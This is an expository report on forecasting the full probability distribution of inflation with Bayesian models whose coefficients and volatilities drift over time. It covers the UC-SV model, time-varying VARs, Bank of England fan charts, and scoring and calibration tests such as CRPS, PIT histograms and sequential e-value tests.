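# Forecasting the whole distribution of inflation with Bayesian models whose parameters change over time

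## What a forecast distribution of inflation is

A density forecast of inflation gives a probability for every range of values that inflation might take at some future date. The more familiar forecast is a single number, such as 2.4% in a year's time, which is not enough for many purposes. A pension fund that must raise pensions in line with prices, up to a cap of 5%, needs to know the chance that inflation will exceed 5%, and a central bank worried about deflation needs to know the chance that inflation will fall below zero. Statisticians call the full set of probabilities, given the data so far, a predictive distribution.

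Since the early 2000s, economists have built forecast distributions of inflation with Bayesian models whose parameters change over time. They do this because inflation was high and erratic in the 1970s but low and stable in the 1990s, and a model with fixed coefficients has to assume that the same process generated both. Letting the coefficients change removes that assumption, but the model can then also fit noise.

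### How the studies measure inflation

The raw material is a price index, and the usual quarterly measure is

πₜ = 400 × log(Pₜ / Pₜ₋₁)

where Pₜ is the index in quarter t and log is the natural logarithm. Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, use this definition for the United States, and so does Pfarrhofer (2021), in *Modeling tail risks of inflation using unobserved component quantile regressions*, for the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area. The log of the ratio is very nearly the proportional change in prices. Multiplying by 100 makes it a percentage, and multiplying by 4 puts it at an annual rate. If the index goes from 100 to 100.6 in a quarter, the formula gives 2.39%. Averaging four successive quarters gives inflation over the year, which is close to the figure in the news.

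Quarterly inflation varies widely. In Pfarrhofer's US consumer price series from 1948 to 2020, the median is 3.0% but single quarters range from −9.3% to 15.9%, and the highest British quarter reached 36.1%. A forecast for a single quarter three years ahead therefore normally has a wider distribution than a forecast of the average rate over those three years, because temporary shocks partly cancel out in the average.

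Inflation forecasts also differ in which prices the index includes. Headline inflation covers everything consumers buy, while core inflation leaves out food and energy, whose prices swing most. The gap between the two can be large. In the Bank of England's November 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), headline inflation was 3.5% in September, and household energy bills and motor fuel accounted for about 60% of the excess over the 2% target. A model that forecasts core inflation well may therefore forecast headline inflation badly. Some authors instead use "core inflation" for the slow-moving level to which long-range forecasts settle, which this report calls the trend.

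### From one number to a distribution

Suppose the forecast for inflation a year ahead is a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 2.4% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The point forecast is the mean, 2.4%. The 5th percentile, the value below which inflation falls 5% of the time, is 2.4 − 1.645, or about 0.76%, and the 95th percentile is about 4.04%. The chance of inflation above 4%, which is 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, is 5.5%. If the standard deviation doubles and the mean stays the same, the point forecast is still 2.4%, but the chance of inflation above 4% rises to 21%.

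A normal distribution is also symmetric, so this forecast gives the same 5.5% probability to inflation below 0.8%. Real inflation risks need not be symmetric, and much of the later research on quantiles (in effect, percentiles) began because researchers suspected they aren't.

### Why fixed parameters failed

The standard deviation of 1.0 can be estimated from past forecast errors, but the estimate depends heavily on the years used. Stock and Watson tested a simple autoregression, a regression of inflation on its own recent past, on US data, using at each date only the data up to that date. For average inflation over the next four quarters, its typical error (the root mean squared error) was 1.89 percentage points in 1970–1983 and 0.62 in 1984–2004. A forecaster who in 1984 had set the width of a distribution from the previous fourteen years of errors would have made it about three times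 too wide for the following two decades.

The Volcker disinflation separates the two periods. The Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker, its chair from 1979 to 1987, pushed interest rates very high to end the inflation of the 1970s, and a long calm followed. In Pfarrhofer's series, most of the US quarters in the top tenth of the distribution fall in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and every extreme quarter from Volcker's departure to 2020 is in the bottom tenth.

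To find out what had changed, Stock and Watson then split inflation into a trend, which shocks move permanently, and temporary noise around it. The standard deviation of the quarterly trend shocks fell from 0.91 points in 1960–1983 to 0.26 in 1984–2004, while that of the noise barely moved, from 0.66 to 0.61. Their tests reject equal standard deviations in the two periods for the trend shocks but not for the noise. They chose 1984 as the dividing line partly with hindsight, but a test that searches over all possible break dates also rejects a stable model at the 1% level.

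The size of the shocks greatly affects the tails. If the trend is exactly 2.4% today and the shocks are normal with the sizes just given, the chance that inflation exceeds 4% in the quarter one year ahead is about 2% with the later period's shocks and about 21% with the earlier period's. Three years ahead, the chances are 7% and 31%.

A model with constant coefficients also misplaces the centre of the forecast. Cogley, Morozov and Sargent (2003), in *Bayesian Fan Charts for U.K. Inflation*, estimated that trend inflation in Britain rose from about 3% in the early 1960s to around 13% in the mid-1970s, then fell to roughly 2.5% after the country adopted an inflation target in 1992. A constant-coefficient model fitted to thirty years of such data pulls its forecasts towards an average of these levels. It also overstates how long shocks last, which gives its bands the wrong shape. Estimating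 the model on a moving window of recent data helps, but only as fast as the old observations leave the window. Stock and Watson concluded that it would be "imprudent" to rely on any fixed-parameter model of inflation, even one that was forecasting well at the time.

### Letting the coefficients drift

The standard way to let parameters change is to write the model in state-space form, as a pair of equations:

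πₜ = xₜ′βₜ + εₜ  (observation equation)

βₜ = βₜ₋₁ + ηₜ  (state equation)

The first equation is a regression of inflation on a list of predictors xₜ, with coefficients βₜ that can change over time. The second makes each coefficient a random walk, so this quarter's value is last quarter's plus a random step ηₜ with mean zero. If the variance of the steps is zero, the coefficients are fixed. If xₜ contains only a constant, βₜ is the trend and the two equations are the trend-plus-noise model above. The version of that model in which the size of the shocks changes over time, called UC-SV, became the standard benchmark in this field.

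We observe only πₜ and xₜ, so the model has to divide each surprise between the two kinds of shock. Suppose inflation is two points above forecast. The next forecast should not change if the surprise is all noise, and should rise by two points if it is all trend. Stock and Watson's estimates imply a rise of about 1.4 points in the first period and 0.7 in the second. The size of the rise depends on the variance of the trend's steps relative to that of the noise. This ratio is hard to estimate precisely from the data, which is one reason to use a Bayesian approach.

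### Priors, posteriors and simulated draws

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantities chosen before looking at the data. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into a posterior, in which the probability of each parameter value is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the observed data if that value were true. In drifting-coefficient models, the most important prior is the one on how much the coefficients change from one period to the next. Cogley and colleagues set theirs close to zero so that the coefficients change only where the data support it. They also ruled out coefficient values under which inflation would explode.

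The model used by Cogley and colleagues has three variables (inflation, the output gap and a short-term interest rate) and 21 coefficients, each with its own value in every quarter for four decades. That makes well over three thousand unknowns before counting the volatilities, and no formula describes their joint posterior distribution. Gibbs sampling draws the unknowns in blocks instead. The computer draws a whole path for the coefficients, taking the step sizes and volatilities as given, then draws the step sizes, taking the coefficients as given, then draws the volatilities, and repeats the cycle. Each block is manageable by itself, though the volatilities need an extra accept-or-reject step. After enough rounds, the draws behave like draws from the joint posterior. Cogley and colleagues ran 100,000 rounds, discarded the first half so that the arbitrary starting point would not matter,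 and kept every tenth draw of the rest, leaving 5,000.

To forecast, the computer simulates one possible future for each of the 5,000 draws. It lets the coefficients and volatilities change randomly from quarter to quarter, draws shocks, and records the resulting path of inflation. A histogram of the 5,000 values for a given quarter is the predictive distribution for that quarter. The 95th percentile is the value that 250 of the values exceed, and if 275 of them are above 4%, the chance of inflation above 4% is 5.5%.

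The predictive distribution is the average of the forecasts the model would make under each possible set of parameters, weighted by the posterior probability of that set. Averaging makes the tails fatter than they would be under a single middle value of the parameters. Suppose the mean of next year's inflation is either 2.0 or 2.8, with equal probability, and the standard deviation is 1.0 in both cases. The chance of inflation above 4% is 2.3% in the first case and 11.5% in the second, so the predictive distribution gives 6.9%. Using the middle value of 2.4 gives 5.5%.

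### Where the spread comes from

Three sources of uncertainty widen the distribution: future shocks, uncertainty about the current parameters, and possible changes in the parameters before the forecast date. Simpler methods often count only the shocks, or the shocks and uncertainty about the current parameters. Cogley and colleagues measured each source's contribution by leaving sources out, using British data up to the end of 2002. Parameter uncertainty and drift made only a slight difference to forecasts one or two years ahead. At five years, leaving out both put the 75th percentile about 0.3 points too low, and leaving out only future drift put it about 0.15 points too low. Almost all of the missing probability was on the high side of the distribution, which includes a return to high inflation.

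That result comes from one forecast date in a calm period, with a prior that leaned against drift, so it does not establish a general rule. Stock and Watson's trend-plus-noise model gives a similar split for the United States. In 1960–1983 the variance of the four-quarter forecast error was 1.99, of which 1.57 came from future movements in the trend, 0.32 from uncertainty about where the trend stood, and 0.11 from temporary shocks. In 1984–2004 the total was 0.35, of which future movements in the trend accounted for 0.13. So in turbulent times, future drift can account for most of the forecast error variance even one year ahead.

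### Reaching further ahead

The horizon is how far ahead the forecast period is. In this report, short horizons are one to four quarters and medium horizons are eight to twelve. Forecasts beyond one quarter can be iterated or direct. An iterated forecast runs a one-quarter model forward repeatedly, as in the simulations above. A direct forecast uses a separate regression for each horizon, such as one that predicts inflation twelve quarters ahead without forecasting the quarters in between.

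Iterating is more efficient if the one-quarter model is right, but direct forecasting is more robust to errors in that model. Marcellino et al. (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tried both on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002. The iterated forecasts were usually more accurate, and their advantage grew at longer horizons. Those models were linear with fixed coefficients, so the result is only a loose guide to models whose parameters change over time.

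The direct method has a further weakness when coefficients drift. The latest twelve-quarter regression we can estimate links predictors from three years ago to inflation today, so its newest coefficient describes a relationship that is already three years old. Quantile regressions, which model a chosen percentile instead of the mean, still mostly use the direct method when they include predictors, because repeating a one-quarter percentile forecast does not give the same percentile at a longer horizon. Repeating a one-quarter 95th percentile forecast twelve times gives the outcome of twelve quarters of unusually high inflation in a row, which happens far less often than one time in twenty.

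### The Bank of England's fan charts

The best-known early published forecast distribution of inflation is the Bank of England's fan chart, which relied on judgement as much as on statistics. *The Inflation Report projections* (Britton, Fisher and Whitley, February 1998) describes its origins. From 1993 the Bank published a central line for inflation with a shaded band around it, as wide as the average forecast error of the past ten years. Inflation should have landed inside the band a little more than half the time, but readers often took its edges for upper and lower limits. In February 1996 the Bank replaced this chart with the fan chart, in which bands of fading red each hold 10% of the probability and together cover 90%.

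Each vertical slice represents a two-piece normal distribution, which has a different spread on each side of its peak. Its three parameters are the most likely outcome, the variance, and the gap between the mean and the most likely outcome, which measures the balance of risks. The Bank started from its past forecast errors, then adjusted the variance and skew to fit its policymakers' views.

Cogley and colleagues compared the Bank's chart of February 2003 with their own model's distribution. For the end of that year, the Bank gave a 7% chance of inflation below 2%, and the model gave about 40%. The Bank gave a 9% chance of inflation above 3.5%, and the model gave 2%. Cogley and colleagues did not claim that either distribution was better. The Bank had information that a three-variable model lacks, and their model, by their own account, had too many parameters to forecast well without outside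 help. Deciding between two such distributions requires scoring rules, which grade a whole distribution against what happened.

The chart has since lost standing. MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* quotes the 2024 review of the Bank's forecasting by Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, which found that fan charts have "weak conceptual foundations" and recommended eliminating them. Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, wrote that the Bank would keep them for now, with widths taken from past forecast errors and the balance of risks described in words. Widths set that way depend on which years supply the errors, the weakness that Stock and Watson's split sample exposed. Taylor (2026), in *Central reservations*, a speech by a member of the Bank's rate-setting committee, defended the idea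 of the chart and blamed its reputation mostly on the central forecasts and skews that went into it.

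## How forecast distributions are scored

The single inflation figure for the end of 2003 was not enough to tell whether the Bank of England's distribution or that of Cogley and colleagues was right, because both allowed for almost any plausible outcome. Judging forecast distributions requires a long run of forecasts and outcomes, a rule for scoring each forecast against its outcome, and some allowance for chance.

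### Calibration and sharpness

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, separate two qualities of a good forecast distribution. Calibration means that outcomes occur as often as the forecasts imply, so inflation should land above the forecast's 95th percentile about one time in twenty. Sharpness is the narrowness of the distributions, which depends only on the forecasts. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. A forecaster who publishes the same historical distribution of inflation every quarter can be well calibrated over the long run but still be little help to a central bank setting interest rates next month.

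The usual check on calibration is the probability integral transform, or PIT. It is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome:

zₜ = Fₜ(yₜ)

where yₜ is the outcome and Fₜ(x) is the forecast probability of inflation at or below x. If the forecast is normal with mean 2.4% and standard deviation 1 point, and inflation turns out to be 4.0%, the PIT is 0.945. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, showed that if every one-step forecast is the correct distribution given past data, the PITs are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. This holds even if the correct distribution changes every quarter, since an outcome falls below the correct 10th percentile 10% of the time whatever the distribution looks like.

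A histogram of the PITs should therefore be flat. A U shape means too many outcomes fell in the tails, so the forecasts were too narrow. A hump in the middle means the forecasts were too wide. If the bars rise from left to right, inflation tended to be higher than the forecasts implied.

The histogram doesn't show the order of the outcomes, so Diebold and colleagues also plotted the correlation of the PITs with their own past values, and did the same for their squared deviations from the mean. Correlation in the PITs suggests that the forecasts miss movements in average inflation, and correlation in the squared deviations suggests that they miss changes in volatility. In a simulation with changing volatility, unchanging forecasts with the right overall shape gave an almost flat histogram, and only the correlation in the squared deviations showed the problem. A constant-variance model of inflation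 could also give an almost flat histogram, even with bands too narrow for the 1970s and too wide for the 1990s.

Diebold and colleagues argued that Bayesian predictive distributions need this check too, because a wrong likelihood gives poor forecasts even when one applies Bayes' rule correctly.

Interval coverage tests are simpler. The forecaster publishes an interval each quarter, for example a 90% interval, and the tester records 1 if inflation falls inside it and 0 if it falls outside. If the intervals are right, the results for one-step forecasts are independent, and each has a 90% chance of being 1. Ten misses in 100 quarters is the correct rate, but ten misses in a row would show that the intervals failed to widen when they should have. A coverage test checks only the interval it uses, while the PITs cover every interval at once.

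A flat histogram is only weak evidence that a forecast is good. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean redrawn at random each period. One forecaster knew the mean and issued the correct distribution. Another ignored the mean and always issued the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is wider. A third issued a wrong distribution every period, chosen at random to be half a point too high, half a point too low or too spread out. All three forecasters' histograms looked flat.

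### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to each pair of forecast and outcome, and a good rule accounts for both calibration and sharpness. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other forecast gives them a worse expected score.

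Some scoring rules look sensible but are not proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that inflation has a 70% chance of exceeding 2%, and the penalty is the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if inflation exceeds 2% and 0 if it doesn't. The average penalty is 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, uses the square of the gap instead. The average penalty is then 0.21 for stating 70% and still 0.30 for stating 100%.

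For whole distributions, the simplest strictly proper rule is the log score:

LS(f, y) = log f(y)

where f is the forecast density. Higher is better, though many authors, Waghmare and Ziegel among them, put a minus sign in front. The log score depends only on the density at the value that occurred, and it falls without limit as that density approaches zero, so a single outcome that the forecast had almost ruled out can dominate an average over decades. It also needs a density, and with quantile models researchers have to smooth a set of percentiles into one first.

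The quantile score grades a single percentile. If q is the forecast of the quantile at probability p, then

QSₚ(q, y) = (y − q) × (p − 1{y < q})

where 1{y < q} equals 1 if the outcome is below the forecast and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Take a 95th-percentile forecast of 4.0. If inflation is 5.0, the score is 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. If inflation is 3.0, the score is (−1) × (0.95 − 1) = 0.05. A miss on the high side costs 19 times as much as one of the same size on the low side.

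This unequal penalty makes the average score lowest when the forecast is the true 95th percentile. Raising the forecast slightly adds 0.05 per point to the score when inflation is below the forecast and subtracts 0.95 per point when inflation is above it. The two effects balance when inflation exceeds the forecast 5% of the time. If inflation is normally distributed with mean 2.4 and standard deviation 1, the correct 95th percentile of about 4.04 has an average score of 0.103. A forecast one point too high averages 0.134, and one a point too low averages 0.189.

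### CRPS and its weights

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is the most common score for whole distributions in this literature:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's cumulative probabilities with those of a perfect forecast, which jump from 0 to 1 at the outcome. Lower scores are better. CRPS has the same units as inflation, and it equals the absolute error when a forecast puts all its probability on one number.

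CRPS is also the quantile score added up over all quantiles. To see this, take a value x above the outcome y, where CRPS adds (1 − F(x))². A forecast quantile qₚ above y has a quantile score of (1 − p)(qₚ − y), which amounts to (1 − p) for every point of the stretch between y and qₚ. The quantiles whose stretch covers x are those with p greater than F(x), and integrating (1 − p) over them gives ½(1 − F(x))². Below the outcome the same steps give ½F(x)². Adding up over all x gives exactly half of the CRPS, so

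CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ QSₚ(qₚ, y) dp

Some papers, including Pfarrhofer, leave out the standard factor of 2. Scores of 0.54 and 0.60 without it become 1.08 and 1.20 with it, but their ratio is 0.90 either way, so papers that differ on this can be compared by their ratios to a benchmark but not by their score levels. Pfarrhofer also approximates the integral with 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th in steps of five, so the result does not depend directly on the 99th percentile.

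The log score and CRPS can rank two forecasts differently. One example is a pair of normal forecasts with mean 2.4%, one with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and the other with 2, scored in a calm quarter, when inflation is 2.4%, and in an extreme quarter, when it is 5.4%.

| Forecast | Log score, calm | Log score, extreme | CRPS, calm | CRPS, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (standard deviation 1) | −0.92 | −5.42 | 0.23 | 2.44 |
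| Wide (standard deviation 2) | −1.61 | −2.74 | 0.47 | 1.99 |

Over three calm quarters and one extreme one, the wide forecast has the better average log score (−1.89 against −2.04) and the narrow one has the better average CRPS (0.78 against 0.85). Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. Only the correct distribution scores best under all of them, and Diebold and colleagues showed that no ranking of two wrong distributions can suit every user.

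A user who cares mostly about one tail may want a score that does too. The obvious shortcut is to grade forecasts only on the quarters when inflation turned out high, but that rewards a forecaster who always predicts high inflation. Multiplying the log score by a weight that depends on the outcome has a similar flaw, because forecasters gain by moving probability into the favoured region whether or not they believe it belongs there. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, avoided this by putting the weights inside CRPS, on the quantiles:

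weighted CRPS = ∫₀¹ w(p) QSₚ(qₚ, y) dp

again up to the factor 2. The score stays proper. The usual weights are these:

| Emphasis | w(p) | At the 5th percentile | At the median | At the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole distribution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both tails | (2p − 1)² | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Left tail | (1 − p)² | 0.9025 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Right tail | p² | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.9025 |

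These tail weights also give considerable weight to the rest of the distribution. Only about 27% of the right-tail weight lies above the 90th percentile, so a model can get a good right-tail score because its 60th and 70th percentiles are accurate. A paper about extreme inflation should also report the quantile score at the 95th percentile.

### Imitating a forecaster in the past

To get a long run of forecasts without waiting decades, researchers run pseudo-out-of-sample tests. They estimate the model on data up to a past date, forecast, score the forecast against what happened, then move forward one period and repeat. Pfarrhofer used the first 50 quarters of data for the initial estimate. That leaves about sixty years of forecasts for the United States, where the series begins in 1948, and about eighteen years for the euro area, where it begins in 1990.

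That study uses an expanding window, so each new estimate uses all the data so far. A rolling window keeps a fixed number of recent observations and drops the oldest each time. This keeps outdated data from distorting a fixed-coefficient model but makes its estimates noisier. An expanding window usually suits a model with drifting coefficients better, because old data already have less influence on its current coefficients.

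A pseudo-out-of-sample test differs from real forecasting because the researcher already knows what happened, and that knowledge can influence the choice of model. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, chose the form of one of their models after seeing which form a standard criterion favoured over the sample. Data revisions are another problem. Statistical offices rarely change consumer price indices much, apart from the seasonal adjustment, but they revise output and money figures for years. Grob and colleagues used each region's data as it stood on one date in 2025, so the predictors in their forecast for 1995 may differ from those published in 1995. A real-time test would use the figures available at each date, which requires an archive of old releases.

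### Is the difference luck?

Suppose model A has a lower average CRPS than model B over 80 quarters. The standard check is the Diebold–Mariano test, which takes the difference dₜ between the two scores in each period and computes

DM = d̄ / √(V/n)

where d̄ is the average difference, n is the number of forecasts, and V is the long-run variance of dₜ, which includes its correlation with its own past. If the two models are equally accurate, DM behaves roughly like a standard normal variable in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 counts as significant at the 5% level. The Amisano–Giacomini test does the same with log scores, with optional weights on parts of the distribution. The weighted version is the one that forecasters can game. Its theory assumes a rolling window of fixed length.

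Both tests depend on a good estimate of V, which is hard to get for inflation. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, note that the usual estimates of V are too low when scores are correlated over time, especially when the correlation is strong or the sample is small. An estimate that is too low can make gains look significant when they aren't.

They also object to the large tables of p-values common in forecasting papers. A table with 20 models and three horizons has 60 comparisons, and if no model were truly better than the benchmark, about three would still appear significantly better at the 5% level. They propose a confidence band that covers all the comparisons at once. When they applied it to the gains from time-varying parameters, the band was much wider than the usual intervals.

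### How little evidence there is at long horizons and in the tails

Forecasts of inflation twelve quarters ahead that are made in consecutive quarters share eleven quarters of future shocks, so their errors are correlated. If a random-walk trend drives inflation, the errors of forecasts made j quarters apart, for j up to 12, have a correlation of 1 − j/12. Twenty years of quarterly forecasts then give 80 errors, but these estimate the average error only about as precisely as seven independent errors would (80/12), and the average squared error only about as precisely as ten would. A single episode, such as the surge of 2021–22, can therefore determine which model scores best at the three-year horizon.

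Diebold and colleagues suggested handling the overlap by splitting the PITs into as many sub-series as there are steps in the horizon. With a twelve-quarter horizon, the first sub-series would hold the 1st, 13th and 25th forecasts and so on. The PITs within each sub-series can then be treated as independent, and dividing the significance level by twelve limits the overall false-alarm rate. They had in mind daily stock returns, which provide thousands of observations. With 80 quarterly inflation forecasts, the method leaves twelve sub-series of six or seven observations, each tested at the 0.4% level, so the tests would detect only gross failures.

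Tail forecasts have a similar problem even one quarter ahead. Over 80 quarters, four outcomes on average should exceed a correct 95th percentile forecast. A test that rejects the forecast when eight or more do will wrongly reject a correct one just under 5% of the time. If the true exceedance rate is 10%, twice the forecast rate, the same test fails to reject the forecast about 45% of the time. These figures assume that exceedances are independent, but in practice they cluster in a few inflationary episodes.

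### Checking calibration as the data arrive

The usual test of whether PITs are uniform, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, has the right false-alarm rate only if the analyst fixes the sample size in advance. Forecasters at central banks check their models repeatedly, often just when something looks wrong, and each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. The August 2026 paper by Grob and colleagues applies a method based on e-values, which treats a test as a series of bets, to address this problem.

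The tester starts with a capital of 1. Before each outcome, the tester fits a flexible curve (a beta distribution) to the past PITs, which can pick up a U shape, a hump or a slope, and bets that the next PIT will follow it. The tester then multiplies the capital by the curve's height at the new PIT. If the forecasts are calibrated, the multiplier averages 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The tester can therefore check the capital every month and stop at any time.

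That guarantee covers one-step forecasts. For a horizon of h months, Grob and colleagues run h separate series of bets, average their peaks and use a higher threshold for rejection. At twelve months, the average must reach about 675 for them to reject at the 1% level.

They tested nine models at horizons of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, on inflation over the previous year in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Three were simple benchmarks: a normal distribution centred on the latest rate, with its width taken from past errors (the no-change forecast); a normal distribution centred on the average of the last 20 months; and the raw distribution of 20 recent values. The others were a small autoregression; three Bayesian vector autoregressions, which forecast many series jointly, with different priors; a dynamic factor model, which summarises many series in a few common factors; and a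 distributional random forest, a machine-learning method. There are 470 one-month forecasts for the United States, starting in 1986, but only 175 for the euro area.

The vector autoregressions did worst. Their distributions were too narrow, especially in the American financial crisis of 2008–09 and the European inflation surge of 2021–22. For one-month US forecasts the capital peaked above 10²², while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected no miscalibration, with p-values between 0.31 and 0.40. At twelve months in the euro area, about 9% of outcomes fell so far into the tails that the PIT was indistinguishable from 0 or 1. These models have constant coefficients and a constant error variance, so their distributions cannot widen quickly in a crisis. At longer horizons the distributions may also be too narrow because the models add up the variances of successive monthly changes as if the errors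 were independent, which understates uncertainty if changes in inflation tend to persist.

The sequential test also shows when the forecasts fail. The factor model's one-month euro-area forecasts pass the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a p-value of 0.815, but the tester's capital starts to climb sharply in late 2022 and reaches about 10⁷. In the United States, the same model's forecasts were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s, and the two faults nearly cancel in the overall histogram. The capital fell during the second period because the tester was still betting that the forecasts were too wide. A fall in capital can therefore mean that the fault has changed direction.

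Grob and colleagues slightly overstate the case for the simplest models when they conclude that these often gave the most trustworthy picture of uncertainty. One month ahead, the capital betting against the autoregression and the no-change forecast passed 100 in both the United States and the euro area, and both models looked calibrated at every horizon only in Switzerland. The best-calibrated model was also not always the most accurate. For the United States, the autoregression had the lowest CRPS one month ahead, at 0.191, but at twelve months its CRPS was 1.005, compared with 0.620 for the random forest.

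The method has little power at long horizons in short samples. At twelve months in the euro area, 61% of outcomes fell beyond the range of the 20 recent values or in its outermost slots, compared with about 10% for a calibrated forecast, yet the capital never rose above 9.5. Splitting the forecasts into twelve series leaves about 14 observations in each, and the procedure places no bets on the first ten.

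## Drifting trends and changing volatility, 2001–2017

Since 2001, economists have built models that, unlike the vector autoregressions Grob and colleagues tested, let both the coefficients and the size of the shocks change. Some are large systems in which dozens of coefficients drift. The most widely used model forecasts inflation from its own past alone, with a drifting trend and two shocks whose sizes change.

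### Vector autoregressions that drift

A vector autoregression regresses each of several variables on recent values of all of them. With two lags and time-varying parameters it is

Yₜ = cₜ + B₁,ₜYₜ₋₁ + B₂,ₜYₜ₋₂ + εₜ,  εₜ ~ N(0, Ψₜ)

Here Yₜ might contain GDP growth, inflation and a short-term interest rate. The vector cₜ contains the intercepts, the matrices B₁,ₜ and B₂,ₜ contain the coefficients on the two lags, and Ψₜ contains the variances and covariances of the shocks. An ordinary vector autoregression has the same form with constant parameters.

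In 2001 Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent estimated a model for the United States in which the intercepts and coefficients followed random walks but Ψ stayed fixed. Christopher Sims objected in a published comment that this model could mistake changes in the size of shocks for changes in the coefficients. If shocks were simply larger in the 1970s, a model with a fixed Ψ cannot represent that directly, so its coefficients will move to account for the large surprises. In 2005 Cogley and Sargent, and separately Giorgio Primiceri, published models with changing shock sizes. Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović (2025), in *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions*, credit these two papers with the framework that is now standard and with showing that Sims's worry was justified, since ignoring changes in volatility can produce spurious drift elsewhere in the model.

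Primiceri's version splits the covariance matrix into two parts:

Ψₜ = Aₜ⁻¹ Σₜ Σₜ′ (Aₜ⁻¹)′

Σₜ is a diagonal matrix of standard deviations, one per equation. Aₜ is a triangular matrix that describes how a shock to one variable moves the others within the same quarter. The elements of Aₜ and the logarithms of the standard deviations follow random walks. Using logarithms keeps the standard deviations positive.

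A time-varying vector autoregression with n variables and p lags has n + n²p + n(n+1)/2 parameters, each with its own value in every quarter. Three variables and two lags give 27 parameters, and four variables and five lags give 94. A few hundred quarterly observations can't determine all of these, so the prior matters a great deal. Researchers usually set aside the first years of data as a training sample to choose it. Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues, for example, fit a constant vector autoregression to 1954–64, centre the prior for the starting coefficients on those estimates, and set its variance to four times that of the estimates.

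### The UC-SV model

Stock and Watson went the other way and kept only inflation. Their unobserved components model with stochastic volatility, UC-SV, has four equations:

πₜ = τₜ + ηₜ,  ηₜ = σ_η,ₜ ζ_η,ₜ

τₜ = τₜ₋₁ + εₜ,  εₜ = σ_ε,ₜ ζ_ε,ₜ

ln σ²_η,ₜ = ln σ²_η,ₜ₋₁ + ν_η,ₜ

ln σ²_ε,ₜ = ln σ²_ε,ₜ₋₁ + ν_ε,ₜ

Inflation πₜ is a trend τₜ plus noise ηₜ, and the trend is a random walk with steps εₜ. The ζ terms are independent standard normal draws. In the last two equations, the log variances of the noise and the trend steps are also random walks, with independent normal steps ν of mean zero and variance γ.

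The only parameter, γ, controls how fast the volatilities can change. Stock and Watson set it to 0.2 instead of estimating it. At that value, each standard deviation typically rises or falls by a factor of about 1.25 in one quarter and about 2.2 over twelve quarters. A later paper by Grassi and Proietti, *Has the Volatility of U.S. Inflation Changed and How?*, gave the model a full Bayesian analysis.

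Fitted to the US GDP deflator, a broad price index covering everything the economy produces, the model gives a more detailed history than the comparison of periods before and after 1984. The standard deviation of the trend steps was about 0.5 points from the mid-1950s to around 1970, nearly 1.5 from then until 1983, and below 0.2 by 2004. The standard deviation of the noise hardly changed. If it is 0.6 and both standard deviations stay fixed, a forecast for the quarter three years ahead has a standard deviation of about 5.2 points with the 1970s trend steps and 0.9 with the 2004 trend steps.

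In the 1970s the model attributed more than three-quarters of an unexpected rise in inflation to the trend. By 2004 it attributed only about 15%, so if inflation was two points above forecast in one quarter, the forecast for later quarters rose by about 0.3 points.

A random walk in the log variance implies gradual change, which might be wrong if volatility jumps, for example when a new central bank chair takes over. Stock and Watson therefore also tried a version that allows occasional large jumps, and its estimates were close to those of the original model.

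### Drawing the trend and the volatilities

The trend and both volatilities are unobserved, and the volatilities enter the model non-linearly. A standard Gibbs sampler for UC-SV repeats the following steps.

1. Draw the whole path of the trend, taking the volatilities as given. With known shock sizes the model is linear and normal, so the Kalman filter can run forward through the data, updating the estimate of the trend each quarter. A backward pass then draws the trend from the last quarter to the first.
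2. Compute the shocks that this path implies. The noise is πₜ − τₜ and the trend step is τₜ − τₜ₋₁.
3. Square each shock and take logs. For the noise this gives ln η²ₜ = ln σ²_η,ₜ + ln ζ²_η,ₜ, a measurement of the log variance with an error added. The error isn't normal, as it has a long left tail. A method that Kim, Shephard and Chib published in 1998 approximates it by a mixture of seven normal distributions, and the computer draws which of the seven applies in each quarter.
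4. Draw the whole path of each log variance. Given the choices in step 3, this is another linear and normal problem, so the method of step 1 works again.
5. If γ is unknown, draw it from its distribution given the changes in the log variances. With γ fixed at 0.2, skip this step.

The measurement error in step 3 has a standard deviation of about 2.2, against about 0.45 for the quarterly change in the log variance, so one quarter's shock is weak evidence about volatility. A Kalman filter with these two numbers gives each new quarter roughly 18% of the weight in its estimate. If volatility suddenly doubles, the estimate takes three or four quarters to move halfway to the new level (in logs), so UC-SV distributions widen with a lag in a crisis.

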